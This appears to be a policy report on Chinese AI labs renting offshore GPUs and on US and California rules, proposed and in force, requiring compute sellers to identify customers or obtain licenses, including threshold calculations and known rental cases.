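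The university's purchase was tiny by the standards of AI training. At Amazon's list price at the time, about $98 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, the money would have rented one machine for about 12 days. At 40 percent utilization, the machine would have performed roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in that time, or 1/30,000 of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The case is good evidence that someone could reach a hyperscaler's chips through a reseller, but it doesn't show that a Chinese lab could train a leading model this way.

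Tencent is reportedly renting about 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's data centers in Southeast Asia for $7 billion over five years (Downing 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). Neither company has said which chips Tencent is renting. If they were H100s, together they could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month.

*Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a direct agreement between the two companies. Tencent would be one of Oracle's largest customers, so Oracle would have known who it was. US rules still permitted such leases at the time, as *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) notes. The reported number of chips is more than 40 times what INF Tech had in Indonesia, and Tencent got them from Oracle, which has a large compliance department.

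### How much Chinese labs depend on rented chips

There is no public figure for the share of Chinese AI training done on rented chips abroad, but the largest companies evidently spend heavily on it. Reuters reported that Apex had paid around $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia. Tencent's capital spending rose 176 percent in a year, to 53 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026. ChinaTechNews attributes the increase mainly to advance payments for computing and to data centers.

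The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. It described DeepSeek as an exception, because the company trained its models in China and had stockpiled Nvidia chips before US controls tightened. A lab's reliance on overseas data centers therefore depends partly on which chips it bought before the controls tightened.

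*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times article from November 2026, cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips.

If that is right, ending offshore rentals would slow Moonshot down considerably without stopping it. But the forecast is one company's, relayed anonymously, and Moonshot could have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. It also assumes a complete loss of access. A lab that expects to fall six months behind has a strong incentive to prevent that, for instance by renting through a company whose Chinese owner is harder to find. The known deals took place when most Chinese labs had little need to hide, so they may be a poor guide to how labs will behave under stricter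 rules.

### Which checks failed

The table sets out what each chip owner seems to have known.

| Reported user | Chip owner | Company in between | Number of chips | Did the owner know the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Megaspeed | Apex, Alibaba's own subsidiary | Tens of thousands on order | It knew Apex |
| INF Tech | Indosat | None reported | About 2,300 | Yes |
| Tencent | Datasection | A third party | Most of about 15,000 | Probably |
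| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | None reported | About 36,000 planned | Yes |
| Shenzhen University | Amazon | Yunda Technology | Unknown, probably few | Unclear |
| Tencent | Oracle | None reported | About 100,000 | Yes |

US law did not generally require the chip owner in any of the six cases to verify who would use the chips or report that information to the government. Sellers had to avoid sanctioned customers and forbidden uses, but nobody has shown that any of these rentals broke those rules.

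Megaspeed is the only case in which a required check may have failed, and the evidence is incomplete. If investigators show that Megaspeed bought chips on Alibaba's behalf, or sent some to China, the suppliers who sold the servers will have failed to check who was buying them, either by missing the real buyer or by ignoring the signs. Stricter identity checks on Megaspeed's customers would not have prevented this, because Megaspeed had Apex's name on its contracts.

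In three cases the owner clearly knew who the user was, and Datasection probably did too. Megaspeed knew it was dealing with an Alibaba subsidiary, though it may not have known whether Apex passed the capacity on. Only the Shenzhen University case fits the common picture of reselling, in which the owner of the machines does not know who the reseller's customer is, and the owner in that case was a hyperscaler.

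These cases therefore suggest that the law left a gap, which sellers of several sizes used openly. They give little evidence that smaller sellers know less about their users. If the government had required chip owners to tell it about large rentals to Chinese-owned companies, most of them could have complied without investigating anyone.

However, smaller companies were distinctive in buying machines with a Chinese user apparently already in mind. Indosat, Datasection and Aolani did this, and Megaspeed seems to have done the same. Such companies may depend on that one customer even for the money to buy the chips. Oracle has many other customers and could lose Tencent without going bankrupt, but it still signed the deal.

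### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Six cases are too few for percentages to mean much, and they are unrepresentative because of how they came to light. Commerce Department investigators noticed Megaspeed before the newspapers did, while journalists made the other five cases public. Reporters are more likely to hear about a billion-dollar contract because many people work on it and some of them talk. Shenzhen University's purchase was small, but it could be found because Chinese public bodies publish procurement documents.

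A user who rented 200 chips through a shell company would probably leave neither kind of trace. If the seller didn't know the real user, none of its employees could tell a journalist who it was. The sample therefore probably overstates how often sellers know their customers, and it can't rule out many small rentals in which a broker or marketplace didn't know who the user was.

Criminal cases don't fill this gap, because they concern smuggling chips rather than renting them. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, all over alleged chip smuggling. In one of the schemes, prosecutors described a "rotating cast" of brokers who helped divert servers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US officials suspect a Thai company of taking part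 in it and Alibaba of being one of several final customers. Once a server is in China, its user doesn't need a cloud account, so no compute seller abroad has a customer to check.

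## US proposals to make compute sellers identify their customers

Before most of those rentals came to light, the US government had drafted a rule requiring American compute sellers to check their foreign customers. The rule began as a response to hacking. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), usually called Executive Order 13984, describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can get the records. President Trump signed the order on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened an account, including a "lessee or sub-lessee".

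Under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, providers would also have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities.

Commerce combined both orders in one proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule apparently never became final, but its text is detailed enough to determine which sellers it would have covered.

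### What counts as a cloud product

The proposal defines an IaaS product much as NIST does, and explicitly includes free trials and bare-metal servers. It sets no minimum size and doesn't mention AI chips, so a company renting out one web server would have the same basic duties as CoreWeave. Commerce thought the definition also covered proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for their users.

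A "US IaaS provider" is any US person that offers an IaaS product. US persons include companies organized under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. Commerce explicitly excluded foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies. A neocloud could therefore set up a Spanish subsidiary to own machines and sign customers in Spain, and those customers would fall outside the rule. This gap could matter because so much of CoreWeave's contracted capacity is abroad.

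### Checking foreign customers

Every provider would need a written Customer Identification Program to separate American customers from foreign ones. The provider would collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign, the provider would have to verify their identities before opening the account, using documents or other evidence. The provider would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

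The program would also set out when to refuse a customer, restrict an account or close it. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Each year they would certify the program to Commerce, list their foreign resellers and report the number of foreign accounts they had failed to verify. The 2021 order had also called for keeping national identification numbers on file, but Commerce dropped that requirement as too burdensome.

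The required information doesn't include what the customer wants the computing for. It may also leave out a corporate parent, because the proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual. If Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, had rented from an American neocloud, the neocloud would have recorded a Singapore company and its beneficial owners. It would probably have come across Alibaba while identifying those owners, but it would not have had to record the parent company, on which the export rules depend.

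### Duties about resellers

The proposal treats an American reseller as a provider, so the reseller would need its own identity program, although it could adopt its supplier's program by agreement. This could affect companies that don't think of themselves as cloud sellers. For example, an American start-up that sublet 250 idle GPUs would be "offering" an IaaS product, so it would probably have to write an identity program and certify it every year.

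Commerce can't as easily regulate a foreign reseller, so the proposal makes the American supplier responsible. The supplier would have to ensure that the reseller had an adequate identity program and give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request. If the supplier learned that the reseller wasn't following the program and hadn't fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. In effect, the proposal would add a flow-down clause to every contract between an American supplier and a foreign reseller.

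The proposal is less clear about sales from a foreign reseller to another reseller. Commerce describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider, which fits the first company in the chain but not the second. The first would have to identify the second, but the text doesn't plainly require it to make the second identify its own customers. The US provider could therefore remain unaware of who the end user is when there are two foreign resellers between them.

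### Reports on large training runs

A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Commerce planned to define such models in later notices, which would update the order's initial threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe any security breaches in the previous four years and how the developer protected its model weights. A bare-metal seller could work out the first few items from its own records, but would have to ask the customer about security.

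The duty applies when the provider has "knowledge" of the training, which includes being aware of a high probability of it, so a seller couldn't avoid the duty by choosing not to learn the facts. It is unclear from the proposal whether renting 32,500 H100s to a foreign company for 90 days would trigger it, since the customer might use them to run a chatbot rather than train a model. The phrase "could result" suggests that it might.

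Four examples illustrate the duty. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly through computing credits and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a large model. In another, the parties agree on a small model, but the deal becomes reportable when they discover during training that the model will meet the technical conditions.

The proposed rule would have required reports only on foreign customers. CoreWeave, for example, would not have had to report on OpenAI, because Executive Order 14110 asked American developers to report on themselves. The rule would therefore have given the government no figures from suppliers to check against the leading American labs' own reports.

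### Exemptions and penalties

A provider could avoid the identity program by setting up an approved program to detect and deter abuse, which would include watching for and responding to warning signs such as suspicious documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would consider how well the provider supervised its resellers, whether it cooperated with investigators and whether it took part in an industry group for sharing threat data. Hyperscalers already have large security teams and would probably find this easier than small sellers would, although the industry group was supposed to help smaller members. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

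Commerce could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in a country with a significant cyberattack problem. Each measure would last up to a year unless Commerce renewed it.

The maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a $5,000 rental, the $250,000 maximum would be 50 times the price. For a $1.2 billion contract like Datasection's, the maximum would be $2.4 billion. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

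### Which sellers the rule would reach

| Seller | Result | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud renting bare metal | Covered, if it is a US person | The definition of an IaaS product names bare-metal servers |
| US reseller | Covered | Commerce counts providers and "any of their U.S. resellers" |
| Foreign reseller | Covered through its American supplier | The supplier "must ensure" that the reseller has an identity program |
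| Marketplace that owns no machines | Probably covered, if American, for some of its listings | A provider is a US person that "offers" a product |
| Data-center landlord | Outside | It rents out space and power, not "processing, storage, networks" |

The word "offers" matters for marketplaces because a company can offer a machine it doesn't own. A platform that takes the customer's money and issues the login seems to be offering the machine, while a broker that only introduces two parties for a commission probably isn't. An American who lists a single machine on a marketplace would also be offering a product, and might need an identity program for it.

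The duties apply only to "US IaaS products", meaning those owned by a US person or operated in the United States. If an American marketplace listed a machine that a Thai company owned and ran in Thailand, the rental would seem to fall outside the rule.

Landlords are the clearest case of a business with no duty to report. In the last of the Bureau of Industry and Security's four examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a building that another company owns. Only the company training the model has to report it.

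The rule would also not have covered four of the six known rentals to Chinese users, because the sellers (Megaspeed, Indosat, Datasection and Aolani Cloud) were foreign companies renting out their own machines abroad. It would have covered Tencent's deal with Oracle only if Tencent's contract was with the American company and not a foreign subsidiary. Even then, Oracle could have rented Tencent the chips after identifying it, which Oracle had evidently done.

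The proposed rule would have helped most with sales through a hyperscaler's reseller, such as Shenzhen University's purchase. Amazon would have had to make sure that its Chinese reseller, Yunda, checked the university's identity. The rule would not have covered the small foreign neoclouds behind most of the larger deals.

### Industry's objections

Commerce received 522 comments by the April 2024 deadline, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many were about cost. Commerce had estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was wide largely because Commerce didn't know how many companies resold cloud services. It assumed 25 affected providers for the low estimate and added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country for the high one, though most of them probably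 sold no cloud services.

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, expected providers to need entirely new compliance teams like those at banks. The Commerce Department had estimated that checking a customer and recording the result would take 20 minutes on average. At that rate, a neocloud with 20 new foreign customers a year would spend less than seven hours a year on checks, while a marketplace with 10,000 would spend about 3,300 hours, or nearly two people's full-time work.

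Voci asked for lighter duties for smaller companies. Commerce had already refused to exempt them, arguing that attackers could do serious damage through a small provider. That argument is good for hackers, who may need only one server, but weaker for frontier AI training, which a seller with a few hundred chips can't support.

Critics also doubted that the checks would work. Voci pointed out that attackers use stolen accounts, prepaid cards and false identities, and may abandon a server before anyone investigates. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), also saw drawbacks in using identity checks as a deterrent and more promise in the abuse-detection alternative. These criticisms apply less to a company renting 32,500 chips for three months, because it has to negotiate a contract first, though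 a well-funded shell company could still pass the checks.

On privacy, Voci argued that European regulators already distrusted American access to their citizens' data and that the rule would deepen that distrust. He also said Commerce had to explain how the training reports could be compatible with the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when providers may disclose customer records. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), the Consumer Choice Center described the rule as a threat to free speech online.

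The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology* replies that a know-your-customer (KYC) check shows the government who the customer is but not what is on the customer's machines, and that banks do the same checks without anyone calling it surveillance. This answers the worry about content better than the one about anonymity, because a dissident who rents a small server may need to hide the facts that a KYC check collects.

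A repeated objection was that US providers would lose foreign customers. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* reported that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, warned that the rule could favor foreign competitors. Voci added that foreign cloud companies generally didn't verify identities, so customers who didn't want to identify themselves could switch to them. He wanted to exempt customers from allied countries. India's rules show that the United States wouldn't be entirely alone, but one other country's rules fall far short of an international standard.

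Finally, providers objected to reporting things they couldn't see, such as a customer's training methods. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' statements about their models. This would suit a bare-metal seller, but a dishonest customer could deny that it was training a large model, so the seller would still need to check such statements against its invoices.

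### The case for a threshold

Several commenters accepted customer checks if they applied only to the largest users. The software industry group BSA thought such checks could play an important role if the government aimed them at the most capable models. It wanted separate rules for the two executive orders, because one dealt with hackers and the other with AI. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* (Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2024), from CSET at Georgetown University, recommended common rules among allies and a compute threshold that Commerce could adjust.

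The Chamber also preferred a threshold if there had to be reports. Voci proposed limiting them to foreign customers who used a set amount of computing, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on export-controlled chips within a set period, such as three months. He argued that without a time limit, a customer could reach the threshold after years of ordinary work. He said reports should cover only the amount and type of computing, which were the only facts a provider could normally see.

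Heim and Egan had given another reason for a threshold in December 2023, before Commerce published its proposal. They thought the government could safely start with narrow limits, because a provider can cut off rented computing at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after shipping it to China. They wanted to deny large amounts of computing to companies on the Entity List, and opposed banning whole countries until there was evidence of a serious danger.

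A threshold addresses much of the objection about cost, because few small sellers could supply 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, and marketplaces wouldn't have to investigate thousands of minor customers. It also reduces the privacy problem, since most customers would never have to identify themselves.

The cost is that it gives up the original purpose of the 2021 order. A hacker with one rented server would never come near the line. Nor would some of the export-control cases. If INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Indonesia each ran at 2.5 petaflops and 40 percent utilization, they would do

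2,304 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

in 90 days, less than a fifth of Voci's figure. Heim and Egan's point about cutting off access also assumes that the seller will obey American instructions. Amazon would, but the United States has much less power over a foreign company that already owns its machines.

### Where the proposal stood in late 2026

Akin Gump expected a final rule when comments closed, but Commerce doesn't seem to have issued one or formally withdrawn the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation ended. AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a March 2025 copy. The CNAS commentary, posted in June 2026, found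 no binding duty on cloud providers to verify customers.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, removing the instructions behind the training reports and the explicit duties about foreign resellers. His 2021 order lasted longer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*, a presidential report to the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, still lists it as an amendment to an earlier emergency order on cyberattacks.

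If the 2021 order remains in force, Commerce could presumably still require identity checks without a new law. It might also be able to restore some of the reseller duties, since that order mentions sub-lessees and reseller accounts. It would need another legal basis to require the reports on AI training.

### California's computing-cluster clause

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large AI models, instead applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", which it defined by what the machines could do. They had to be usable for AI training, connected by data-center networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and theoretically capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

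The bill would have required operators to obtain a customer's identity, payment details and business purpose before the customer used enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Covered models were generally those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's work promptly. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill applied to American customers too, so a neocloud would have had to collect this information from companies such as OpenAI.

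The size test would have excluded most small sellers. At an H100's 16-bit speed, reaching 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second takes

10<sup>20</sup> / (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 101,000 chips.

A typical new neocloud cluster of 2,048 H100s has about a fiftieth of that capacity. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster exactly at the threshold could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. A somewhat smaller cluster could therefore train a covered model in a few months, and its operator would have no duties.

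The bill didn't specify a number format, however, and chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Counting an H100's 8-bit speed would halve the number of chips required to about 50,500. Nvidia's GB300 chips can do roughly 15 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, so fewer than 7,000 of them would reach the threshold. The 249 racks that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered would be below the threshold at 16 bits but well above it at 4 bits. A regulator would have had to decide which speed counted before a neocloud could know whether the law applied to it.

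For sellers other than neoclouds, coverage depends mostly on the word "operates". A bare-metal neocloud still operates the cluster it rents out, so it would be covered if the cluster was large enough. American and foreign resellers generally wouldn't be covered unless they ran the machines themselves. A hyperscaler that rented a whole cluster and put its own cloud service on it might count as an operator alongside the neocloud. A marketplace with no machines of its own wouldn't be covered, and the scattered machines listed on its site wouldn't form a single cluster anyway. A landlord would almost certainly not be covered either, because it runs the building and not the computers.

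Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller ones could also be dangerous. He didn't single out the cluster clause, but California left it out of SB 53, the narrower law on AI developers it passed a year later.

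## The US export rule on remote access to chips

The 2024 proposal stalled, and a binding US rule on large chip rentals came instead from export control law. That law had long treated renting a computer differently from buying one. In January 2009, BIS said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its export rules. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

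The reasoning was that an export happens when hardware, software or controlled technology leaves the country. A customer who logs in to a remote machine receives the results of a calculation but not the machine. As long as the customer can't download the provider's software, the provider hasn't exported anything.

### Steps before the rule

In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes one exception for 18 allies and partners and another for small shipments to any country not under an arms embargo. The rule also created a "universal validated end user" status, through which companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build data centers around the world.

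Preapproval suited hyperscalers, which build in many countries. For a small neocloud in a country such as Thailand, the small-shipment exception would have mattered more. It let each buyer receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the rule covered mainstream computing products "regardless of use case or cluster size" and criticized its country-by-country quotas (SIA, 2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

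The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. From January 2026, it would consider applications to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The change applied only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A US laboratory had to test the chips, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

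BIS also required Chinese buyers of H200s to have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. Its similar proposal for American cloud companies was still unfinished at the time.

The January policy did not relax the rules for Chinese companies operating outside China. BIS still presumed it would refuse a license for H200s going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even though the parent company in China could now apply for the same chips with some chance of approval.

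On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that sales to such subsidiaries still require a license. The requirement took effect in November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to a different part of the regulations, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. When the bureau stopped enforcing that rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

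The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they had already received without a license. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, notes that this reassurance applied only to "bona fide operators" that otherwise followed the rules. The guidance also did not add restrictions on rentals.

### What the new rule controls

The remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

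Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment. It is an "interim final rule", so it already applies, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may revise it.

The new section of the regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, makes the license requirement for a chip depend on who will use it, without declaring that renting out the chip is an export. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a transfer is a change of use or user within one foreign country.

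Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old opinions considerably but does not entirely overturn them. The rule still does not require a license for a rental too small to count as significant.

The rule applies to chips of US origin even when a foreign company builds them into its own server. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this exemption does not apply here.

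In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, BIS promises to review license applications case by case, so the license requirement is not a ban. On paper, a license to rent chips to a Chinese company abroad is easier to get than a license to sell chips to that company, though BIS could still refuse most applications.

### What a seller has to know

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal, so a seller that ignores obvious signs still counts as knowing. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

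Under the remote access rule, a seller checks customers to find out whether it needs a license, whereas the written identity program in the 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer, however small. A neocloud may have a good defense if it investigates a customer carefully and is deceived by forged ownership records, but probably not if it rents 2,000 chips to a newly formed Singapore company without asking who is behind it.

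Whether a customer counts as Chinese depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not just on where the customer is located. Apex, the Singapore company that rented from Megaspeed, would count as Chinese because Alibaba is its parent. A minority Chinese shareholder would not automatically make a customer Chinese, though the seller would need to check whether that shareholder controlled it in practice. A start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore is harder to classify. If the move is genuine and the start-up has no Chinese parent, it may fall outside the rule even if its staff and investors haven't changed.

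The rule covers computing provided directly or indirectly "to or for" such a company. A seller that knows a Chinese company is behind a middleman therefore still needs a license. The wording also seems to avoid the weakness that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy saw in a law limited to IaaS, since companies can also provide computing power through a managed platform.

It is less clear how to count shared services. Suppose a Chinese company uses a chatbot that runs on 5,000 chips in Japan and also serves thousands of other customers. The company has indirect access to some computing power but doesn't control any particular number of chips. The operator would have to estimate the company's share from the company's traffic.

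The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed, because BIS thinks they don't pose the same security threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems and also train language models.

The same chips can be used for recommender systems and language models. A seller running a managed cluster might be able to tell from its job records whether a customer had switched from one to the other, but a bare-metal seller would mostly have to trust the customer. The classifiers that separate training from inference don't solve this problem, because developers train recommender systems too.

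### Where the threshold falls

Computing power becomes "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it uses. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, these chips would perform

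760 × 3.08 × 10<sup>21</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

That is about 1/43 of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the 2024 proposal. A cluster at the threshold would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Renting the cluster for 90 days would cost about $3.6 million at $2.20 per GPU-hour.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A GB200 scores about 40,000 TPP, so 300 of them reach it. A GB300 scores about 60,000 because of its speed with 4-bit numbers, so 200 are enough, which is less than three full racks.

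Most of the known rentals were far above this threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Indonesia would total around 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would exceed it more than 100 times over. Shenzhen University could afford only one machine with eight H100s, about 1 percent of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered its purchase.

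A seller can check whether a rental would exceed the threshold before the rental begins, but the threshold does not depend on how long the rental lasts. A customer could rent 700 H100s for two years and do about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without reaching the threshold, while a customer that rented 800 for a week would exceed it.

It is harder to tell whether the threshold applies to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing provided to "companies" in the restricted group, which suggests the combined total. BIS's own introduction refers to access for "an entity", which could mean each customer separately. If three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 300 H100s in the same building, their total would be about 14 million TPP. The data center would need a license under the first reading but not the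 second, so a cautious operator would use the total.

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A neocloud can't avoid the rule by placing 500 H100s for one Chinese customer at each of two linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also thinks industry should comment on the method of adding up sites.

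The definition fits a network run by one company better than a set of unrelated sellers. Suppose a Chinese lab rented 700 H100s from each of ten neoclouds and connected them itself, using a low-bandwidth method like DiLoCo. Together, the 7,000 chips could do about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. The lab might treat the ten sites as a unified whole, but each neocloud would see only its own 700 chips and some outside traffic. Even if the ten sites legally counted as linked, the sellers might all lack the knowledge that triggers the license requirement.

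### Chips already abroad

The remote access rule covers later changes of use as well as new shipments. A rule limited to new shipments would have missed the machines that Chinese companies were already renting. If a Malaysian neocloud buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 1,000 to a Chinese lab, it needs a license for the change, even though the machines stay in the same racks. According to BIS, the data center's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer", must obtain the license.

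Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, from November 19, 2026 to February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". This penalty would hurt a growing neocloud, which needs new chips to compete, much more than a company that has bought all the machines it wants and plans to rent them out until they wear out.

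BIS also makes claims about whether earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. They could matter to sellers that relied on the old opinions. A neocloud that applies for a license would tell BIS about its past rentals, so before applying it may want to know whether BIS considers them violations.

### Five more countries

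The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others to the list. The small-shipment exception in the AI Diffusion Rule no longer exists, so even a Thai neocloud buying one eight-chip server would apparently need a license.

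Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the required reports are filed (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption favors American neoclouds over local and European ones. CoreWeave, which has contracted for capacity in Indonesia, could bring in chips under the exemption, while Amsterdam-based Nebius would need a license.

This exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. CoreWeave would still need a license to supply compute above the TPP threshold from its Indonesian site to a Chinese company.

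### Chips inside the United States

The rule does not appear to cover chips that a company buys and uses in the United States. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Installing a chip in Texas is none of these, since an in-country transfer must take place in a foreign country. BIS's introduction refers to data centers "wherever located", which could suggest wider coverage, but BIS also describes its aim as controlling computing power in "foreign data centers".

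The table shows how the seller's headquarters and the machines' location combine. It assumes that the chips are H100s and that the Chinese company isn't using them for recommender systems.

| Seller and site | License to bring in chips for a local customer? | License to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese company? |
|---|---|---|
| US neocloud in Texas | No | No |
| US neocloud in Malaysia | No, with reports | Yes |
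| Malaysian neocloud in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese neocloud in Japan | No | Yes |

An American neocloud can therefore keep a Chinese customer by moving the customer's work to a site in the United States, unless another restriction applies, such as those on support for weapons or military intelligence. The legal position is less certain if the neocloud links sites in Texas and Spain into a single system. The chips in Texas wouldn't need a license, but they might count toward the total that determines whether the chips in Spain do.

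There is a reasonable argument for treating domestic chips differently. A customer can rent a server in Texas without smuggling it out of the country, and US authorities can order an American operator to cut off a customer much more easily than they can order a Malaysian operator to do so. But they can only do this if they know about the customer. The rule adds no duty to verify or report the customers of machines in the United States, so it leaves open the gap that the CNAS commentary criticized. BIS could therefore know more about the machines a Chinese lab uses in Malaysia than about those it uses in Texas.

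### A small neocloud, a broker and a subtenant

A Japanese neocloud that bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers could rent 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing lab without a license, because they total 7.9 million TPP. Renting the lab 300 more would raise the total to 12.6 million, so the neocloud would have to apply for a license before supplying them. A neocloud with only 700 H100s and no linked sites could rent all of them to the lab without applying.

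The threshold exempts many of the smallest sellers, including most people who list a single machine on a marketplace. But the rule covers a typical new neocloud cluster of 2,048 H100s, which has about 32 million TPP. Sellers of that size have to find out who ultimately owns a customer, which many have never had to do.

A broker's position depends on whether it only arranges the deal or rents out the chips itself. If it introduces a Chinese lab to the Japanese neocloud and takes a commission, the neocloud signs the contract and makes the transfer. If the broker rents 800 chips in its own name and gives the lab a login, the broker might be the "other party making the transfer". The broker could also be liable for helping someone else violate export rules, which is a separate offense.

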